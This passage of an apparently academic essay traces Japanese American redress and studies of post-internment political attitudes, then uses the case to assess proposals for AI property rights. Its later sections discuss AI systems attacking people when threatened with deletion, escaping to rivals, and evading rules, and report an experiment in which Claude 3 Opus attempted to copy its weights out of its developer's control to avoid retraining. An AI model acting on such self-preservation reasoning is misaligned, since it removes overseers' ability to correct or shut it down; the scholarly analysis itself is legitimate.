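Legal equality did not settle whether the government had been wrong to remove people in 1942, or what it owed them. Many former inmates rarely discussed the camps, even with their children. During the 1970s, Nisei activists and many Sansei, the third generation, began to demand an apology and compensation.

The JACL supported a federal inquiry as a first step. Congress created the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians in 1980. The commission heard more than 750 witnesses over 20 days of hearings, and in 1983 it recommended a national apology and $20,000 for each survivor.

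Other campaigners went back to the courts. Fred Korematsu, Gordon Hirabayashi and Minoru Yasui had each broken the wartime curfew or removal orders, and the Supreme Court had upheld their convictions. In the early 1980s, researchers found documents showing that government lawyers had withheld important evidence from the Court, including intelligence that contradicted General DeWitt's claims. A federal judge cancelled Korematsu's conviction in November 1983. Another judge cancelled Yasui's without ruling on the government's conduct, and Hirabayashi won his case in an appeals court in 1987. These decisions cleared the three men but could not overturn the Supreme Court's wartime rulings. The Court did not repudiate *Korematsu* until 2018.

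A third group, the National Council for Japanese American Redress, led by William Hohri, sued the government in 1983 for about $27 billion on behalf of everyone it had confined. One of the group's claims was that the government had taken property without paying for it. A trial judge dismissed the case because the deadline for suing had passed. In 1986 an appeals court revived the property claims of people who had never received an award under the 1948 claims law, because the government had hidden evidence they needed. The Supreme Court then ruled that the appeal had gone to the wrong court, and the correct court upheld the dismissal in 1988. No court ever decided whether the property losses of 1942 were an unconstitutional taking.

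In Hirschman's terms, the redress campaign was voice on a large scale. The activists spent a decade petitioning Congress and filing suits, so they had probably not given up on American institutions. But angry people can use courts without trusting them, and the activists were not typical of everyone who had been in the camps.

### The Civil Liberties Act of 1988

Supporters in the House of Representatives numbered their redress bill 442, after the Nisei combat team. President Reagan signed the final version on August 10, 1988. In the act, Congress apologized on behalf of the nation and offered $20,000 to each eligible survivor, regardless of how much the person had lost. Payments began in October 1990, with the oldest people first, and eventually went to 82,219 people, at a cost of about $1.6 billion.

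| Who applied? | What did they receive? |
|---|---|
| Citizens and permanent residents of Japanese ancestry whom the government had removed or confined, if alive on August 10, 1988 | $20,000 |
| Families of eligible people who died after that date but before payment | The $20,000, if a spouse, child or parent survived |
| Families of people who died before that date | Nothing |
| People who moved to Japan while the war was going on | Nothing |
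| People of Japanese ancestry whom the United States had brought from Latin America and interned | Usually nothing at first, then $5,000 under a 1998 settlement |

The cut-off date excluded most of the Issei. Someone who arrived in 1924 at the age of 18 would have been 82 when Reagan signed the law, and most Issei had arrived earlier. Most of the people who had been barred from owning farmland had therefore died, and the money went largely to their children. The act did not cover the land laws, which the states had passed. Accepting the payment is also weak evidence of restored trust, because people who still distrusted the government had reason to take $20,000.

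### Political interest twenty years after the camps

The survey from the 1960s is better evidence of how people felt before redress. It covered 4,153 people: 1,047 Issei, 2,304 Nisei and 802 Sansei. About 67% had been confined, another 18% had a relative in the sample who had been, and 15% were in neither group.

Komisarchik and colleagues compared these groups, adjusting for age, sex, generation and where people had lived before the war. On a scale from 0 (no interest in politics) to 3 (a great deal), former inmates scored 0.13 points lower than people with no link to the camps, with a 95% margin of error of 0.09. The gap is equivalent to 13 in every 100 people choosing an answer one step lower. People who had not been confined themselves but had a relative who was scored 0.18 points lower.

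The researchers interpret the second result as disengagement passed down within families. That is plausible, though it is a little surprising that having a relative in the camps seems to matter as much as being there. The families may also have differed in ways the survey did not record, and the researchers do not claim that the comparison proves causation.

Spending longer in the camps was also associated with greater distrust of the government. Each extra year was associated with a 4.2 percentage point rise in the share who thought that most people in government did not care about the average man. But the War Relocation Authority first released young people it considered loyal and held those it distrusted longer, so some people may have stayed longer because they already distrusted the government. Controlling for age only partly corrects for this.

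The strongest part of the study compares people sent to different camps. Families could not choose their camp. Within each district, the Army mostly sent people wherever there was space, so families from Los Angeles County ended up in Arizona, Colorado, Wyoming and Arkansas. Among people from the same area, earlier politics should therefore have had little to do with which camp they went to. The researchers confirmed that age and sex did not predict it either.

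The table shows the estimates for people who had been confined themselves. "Unclear" means that the margin of error includes no effect at all.

| Outcome in the 1960s | Camps with demonstrations | Camps with violence involving inmates |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in politics, 0 to 3 | 0.05 lower (unclear) | 0.075 lower |
| Distrust of government | 8 points higher | 2 points higher (unclear) |
| Share asked by others for political advice | 2.4 points lower | 2 points lower (unclear) |
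| Preference for orderly leaders over protest, −1 to 1 | 0.08 higher | 0.08 higher |

Neither the number of guard towers nor soldiers' use of force against inmates had a consistent effect. *Detainment and Detachment* (Komisarchik et al.) therefore argues that conflict within the community did more lasting damage than harsh treatment by guards. Its explanation is that people who disagreed about whether to cooperate or resist had little to unite around politically.

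The results depend heavily on how the researchers classified a small number of camps. They counted Manzanar, Poston and Jerome as violent but not Tule Lake, despite the beatings and the murder there. Komisarchik lists both Tule Lake and Manzanar as places of violent uprisings. There were only ten main camps, so reclassifying one of the largest could change the estimates considerably.

The greater distrust of government in those camps may reflect how officials behaved rather than divisions among inmates, since inmates usually demonstrated against the camps' administrators. The question about leaders asked what kind people would have preferred during the removal. The researchers treated a preference for order over protest as a sign of disengagement, but it could equally have been a practical judgement about what would have kept families safe.

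In an interview with the Harvard Kennedy School, Maya Sen said former inmates and their relatives were much less likely to participate in politics. The study doesn't support a claim that strong, because the differences are small and the researchers did not report results on voting. Japanese Americans have since been one of the most politically active Asian American groups. Sen's suggestion that they would have been even more active without the incarceration is reasonable, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

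The evidence therefore points to both renewed attachment and some withdrawal. An Issei could become a citizen in 1953 and still prefer to avoid politics, and a Nisei could vote in every election while doubting that officials cared about ordinary people. The survey ended in 1968, so it cannot show whether the 1988 apology changed anyone's mind.

### Children's names after Pearl Harbor

The economist Martin Saavedra found in *Kenji or Kenneth?* (2021) that Japanese American parents gave their children more American first names after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

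A name is useful evidence because parents choose it for their own reasons rather than in response to official questions. But it is also public, and a child called Kenneth might attract less hostility than one called Kenji, so parents could have chosen an American name out of attachment to the United States or out of fear. The change still suggests that many families responded to suspicion by trying to fit in rather than by turning towards Japan, at least in public.

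### Can any of this isolate the effect of the land laws?

None of these studies isolates the effect of the land laws. Saavedra's finding concerns the response to Pearl Harbor, 28 years after California's land law took effect. Komisarchik and colleagues compared people from the same areas, which makes their results on the camps more convincing but leaves little difference in the land laws those people had lived under.

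If the land laws had caused lasting disaffection, Issei farmers should have been slower than Issei shopkeepers to become citizens after 1952 and more distrustful of government in the 1960s. The survey might have allowed this comparison, but Komisarchik and colleagues did not report one. For now, Fred Oyama's letter is the most direct evidence that a land law changed how someone felt. But Oyama was a citizen whose land the state tried to take, not one of the many Issei who could never own land.

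## What does the case imply for AI systems with limited economic rights?

Some scholars now argue that AI systems should be able to own property, because a system that owns nothing has little to lose by turning on the people who control it. This argument resembles the idea that the land laws made Japanese Americans disloyal. The Japanese American case is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that restriction alone brings revolt, but it is little evidence of how a party strong enough to win would behave. It is more informative about whether the stronger side keeps its promises.

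### Trade instead of attack

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, published in the *Virginia Law Review*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them. They are concerned with future systems that are roughly as capable as people, can carry out long-term plans and might pursue goals their makers never intended. Under current law, such a system would be property, and its owner could delete or retrain it at will. Because that would stop the system from achieving its goals, it would have a reason to strike first, and people who foresaw this would have a reason to strike even earlier.

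Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict as a game between two players, with illustrative scores.

| | People attack | People leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI systems leave people alone** | AI systems 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AI systems are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each. They would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

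Threatening the AI systems with punishment would not help, because they already expect destruction. A right not to be deleted might help, but people would have to give something up to grant it. To make obedience worthwhile, people would have to leave the AI systems more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting. People could do this and still keep more than the 3,000 they would get from peace if a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999.

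Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. An AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In the model, each side gains 3 from every completed trade and can then trade again, while a successful attack gives the attacker 5,000 once and ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it would have gained from a successful attack.

### What if the law limits trade?

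Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems rights to self-improvement, self-copying and broad privacy, and they suggest banning AI investment in weapons or political influence. Lawmakers might add other limits, as California did when it barred the Issei from leasing farmland.

The article does not calculate the effect of such a limit, but its numbers allow us to. If a cap halves the gain from each trade to 1.5, trade needs 3,334 rounds to beat a successful attack (5,000 / 1.5 ≈ 3,333.3), twice as many as without the cap. Trade is still worth more if it can continue that long.

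That result depends on how much the system discounts later gains, meaning how much less it values them than present ones. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and note that including it would generally just require more rounds, but with enough discounting, no number of rounds is enough. If each round's gain is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series of trades at 3 is worth 3/*d*. This exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%, or below 0.03% under the cap. With one trade a day, those limits are roughly 20% and 10% a year, so a cap could make attack the better choice for a system whose discount rate falls between them.

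### A party with little chance of winning

The 5,000 is the reward for a successful attack. If a failed attack brings nothing, the expected reward is 5,000 times the chance of success. We also assume that there is time for 1,000 trades, and that a party with no right to trade still gets 100 if it lives peacefully. Salib and Goldstein do not make these further assumptions.

| The party's rights | Value of staying peaceful | Attack pays only if its chance of success is above |
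|---|---|---|
| No trade | 100 | 2% |
| Capped trade | 1,500 | 30% |
| Full trade | 3,000 | 60% |

A party with a 1% chance of winning expects only 50 from an attack, so it stays peaceful in all three cases. With a 50% chance it expects 2,500, so full trading rights would keep it peaceful but capped rights would not. With an 80% chance it would attack in all three cases, unless there was time for more trades.

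Salib and Goldstein reach a similar conclusion about AI systems weak enough for people to control easily. Such systems gain nothing by attacking, so giving them rights hardly affects the danger. This reasoning assumes that the weak party expects to survive if it doesn't attack. If it expects to be destroyed whatever it does, even a poor chance of winning is worth taking.

Japanese Americans were such a small minority that a revolt would have had almost no chance of success. The model predicts that such a group will stay peaceful with or without land rights, so their conduct cannot show whether land rights keep the peace. But it is evidence against the claim that restriction alone causes revolt, because the land laws restricted them for decades and they did not revolt.

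The case is a somewhat better test of whether an excluded group will help a rival. A single spy or saboteur could have helped Japan, even with no chance of defeating the United States alone. Salib and Goldstein mention a similar risk, that an AI system might escape to its owner's competitor in return for resources or a little freedom. Japan tried to recruit Japanese Americans, and there is evidence that only a few helped.

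The case is modest evidence about people and weaker evidence about AI systems. Each Japanese American made a separate decision, so a few could side with Japan while the rest did not. Salib and Goldstein treat all AI systems as one player, partly because copies of a system that share goals and can coordinate may behave as one. If they do, a willingness to change sides could appear in every copy at once.

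A commenter on *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an online essay in favour of legal rights for AI systems, doubts human comparisons more generally. The commenter says that expecting AI systems to rebel over property but happily obey other laws is an "unjustified extrapolation from your experience as a human". Most people follow social norms without calculating whether they benefit, but an AI system might not. A system built to make paperclips could make more if it owned property, and perhaps more still if it also secretly started a pandemic. The essay's author replies that a system of roughly human ability would risk deactivation by committing crimes, and could make more paperclips by trading openly.

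The commenter's doubt applies to reassuring lessons from history as much as to alarming ones. If the Issei remained peaceful because of family ties and respect for the law, their example gives little evidence of how an AI system with neither would behave.

### Do economic rights reduce strife?

In their introduction, Salib and Goldstein suggest that the benefits of trade may explain why countries that respect the economic rights of marginalized minorities "tend to have less domestic strife". The Japanese American case would be relevant to that claim, but the evidence they cite is a randomized experiment by Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo, published in 2019. In the experiment, Israelis who had the opportunity to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This suggests that a financial stake can change how people vote. The experiment did not change any minority's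 legal rights or compare strife between countries.

Salib and Goldstein also cite a study of Indian cities, where a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims is associated with less religious conflict today. That study is closer to their claim because it concerns groups within one country, but it is about trade rather than rights. Piazza's study of discrimination and terrorism would have supported them better, though Fearon and Laitin's study of civil war would not.

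Writers on AI rights have taken their historical examples from other cases. Salib and Goldstein describe the Portuguese Inquisition, which stifled trade by seizing merchants' wealth. *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last edited in January 2026, discusses the removal of the Cherokees and several slave revolts, but not Japanese Americans. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) does not mention them either.

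*The case for AI property rights* argues that AI systems with property would avoid seizing anyone else's, because each would fear becoming the next victim. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's model, this argument does not require AI systems to want human labour. It fails if one system becomes far stronger than all the others, or if AI systems coordinate so well that they can rob people without fearing one another. The essay also warns that denying rights to all AI systems would give them a reason to unite against people, as enslaved people in Haiti united against their enslavers. Exclusion from farmland was far milder than slavery, so the Japanese American case can't show whether that warning is right.

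### Would rights make AI systems more powerful?

A system with money could buy computing power, influence or weapons. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could therefore increase the danger in some cases. The worst case is a system that threatens people but could still lose to them. It might use its rights to grow stronger, then attack once people could no longer hurt it or offer it anything useful.

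They still expect rights to reduce the overall risk because, in their model, a system of this moderate strength would attack if it had no rights. If the model is wrong and the system would have stayed peaceful without rights, giving it property only adds danger.

Their remedy is to attach duties to the rights. A court could fine an AI system that owned property or bar it from certain kinds of business, but these penalties would not deter a system that had nothing to lose. Limits also encourage workarounds, as the land laws did. The commenter on *Consider granting AIs freedom* expects a system to look for ways around any rule that keeps it from something it wants. The Issei's workaround was a harmless way to keep farming, but an AI system that got around a ban on buying weapons would be dangerous.

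Other critics, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Harari, worry that rights would make it harder to switch off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon answer that the law could require an off-switch even for an AI system it recognized as a person. They distinguish deleting a system from suspending it with its data saved. Suspension restricts the system's liberty, much as quarantine restricts a person's, but the system can later resume where it stopped.

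Alexander and Simon propose that a board of people and AI systems review each suspension. The suspended system would have a representative and a right of appeal, and the government might have to justify at regular reviews why it should stay off. They argue that such a guarantee would also make people safer, because a system that expects to resume has less reason to resist suspension.

### Would AI systems believe the promise?

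These proposals depend on promises that the stronger side could break. Even with contracts, people and AI systems could still attack each other in Salib and Goldstein's game. If people are going to attack, an AI system gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trying to trade.

A cap on trade makes this problem much worse, as a further calculation with their numbers shows. Let *q* be the chance that people attack, and *V* the total an AI system would earn from trade. Trading is its better choice if

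(1 − *q*)(*V* − 5,000) > 1,000*q*.

Capped trade overtakes a successful attack at 3,334 rounds, when its *V* is 5,001. Even then, a *q* of just 0.1% makes attacking better, so capped trade is the better choice only for a system that trusts people almost completely. Full trade over the same number of rounds has a *V* of 10,002, and trading is better unless *q* is above about 83%.

Salib and Goldstein think AI systems could trust contract rights because people would also profit from those rights. They note that American courts enforce the contracts of non-citizen immigrants, who cannot vote in many elections. Few governments tax such groups so heavily that their rights become worthless, since that would destroy the gains from trade.

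The Issei do not appear in this argument, and they are an awkward example for it. Their farming benefited landlords and shoppers, yet California's voters banned them from leasing farmland. The model cannot show how this happened because it treats people as a single player, whereas in California rival farmers could gain from the ban while landlords lost tenants.

Hawaii better fits the argument that shared economic gains protect a group. General Emmons delayed mass removal there partly because he needed workers of Japanese descent. Such gains may protect a group mainly when they go to the people who decide how to treat it.

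The removal also bears on Alexander and Simon's safeguards. The Nisei were citizens with a constitutional right to due process, but the government confined them without individual hearings. Alexander and Simon acknowledge that an immediate threat can justify suspending some protections. An AI system would have reason to doubt a guarantee that might fail in an emergency. Japanese Americans received redress 46 years later, but such late redress would be useless to a deleted AI system.

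Alexander and Simon report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has voluntarily committed to preserving the weights (the numbers a model needs to run) of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This commitment is company policy, and a model could not enforce it in court.

### What could experiments on AI models show?

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that controlling AI systems by threat encourages them to hide their goals. She cites a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues on Claude 3 Opus. In one setup, the model had information about new training that conflicted with its existing preferences, and an opportunity to copy its weights out of the company's control. It tried to copy them 35–80% of the time, compared with 0.5% without that information.

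The experiment shows that the threat of forced change can lead at least one model to attempt escape under artificial conditions. It compared a threat with no threat, so it does not show whether payment or rights would prevent this. To test Salib and Goldstein's idea, researchers would have to keep the threat the same and vary the offer. They could offer some models a way to object to the training, others a payment to spend on their own goals, and the rest nothing. The offers would have to be believable, since otherwise a model might behave as if there were none.

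If researchers can retrain a model for refusing, its cooperation would be as hard to interpret as answers to the loyalty questionnaire.

Better evidence would be a model that kept an agreement when it stood to gain from breaking it and nobody seemed likely to find out, but that is difficult to arrange. Sekatskaya also describes 2026 work in which Wes Gurnee and colleagues examined the internal activity of Claude models and found signs that the models had identified test scenarios as fake before writing anything.
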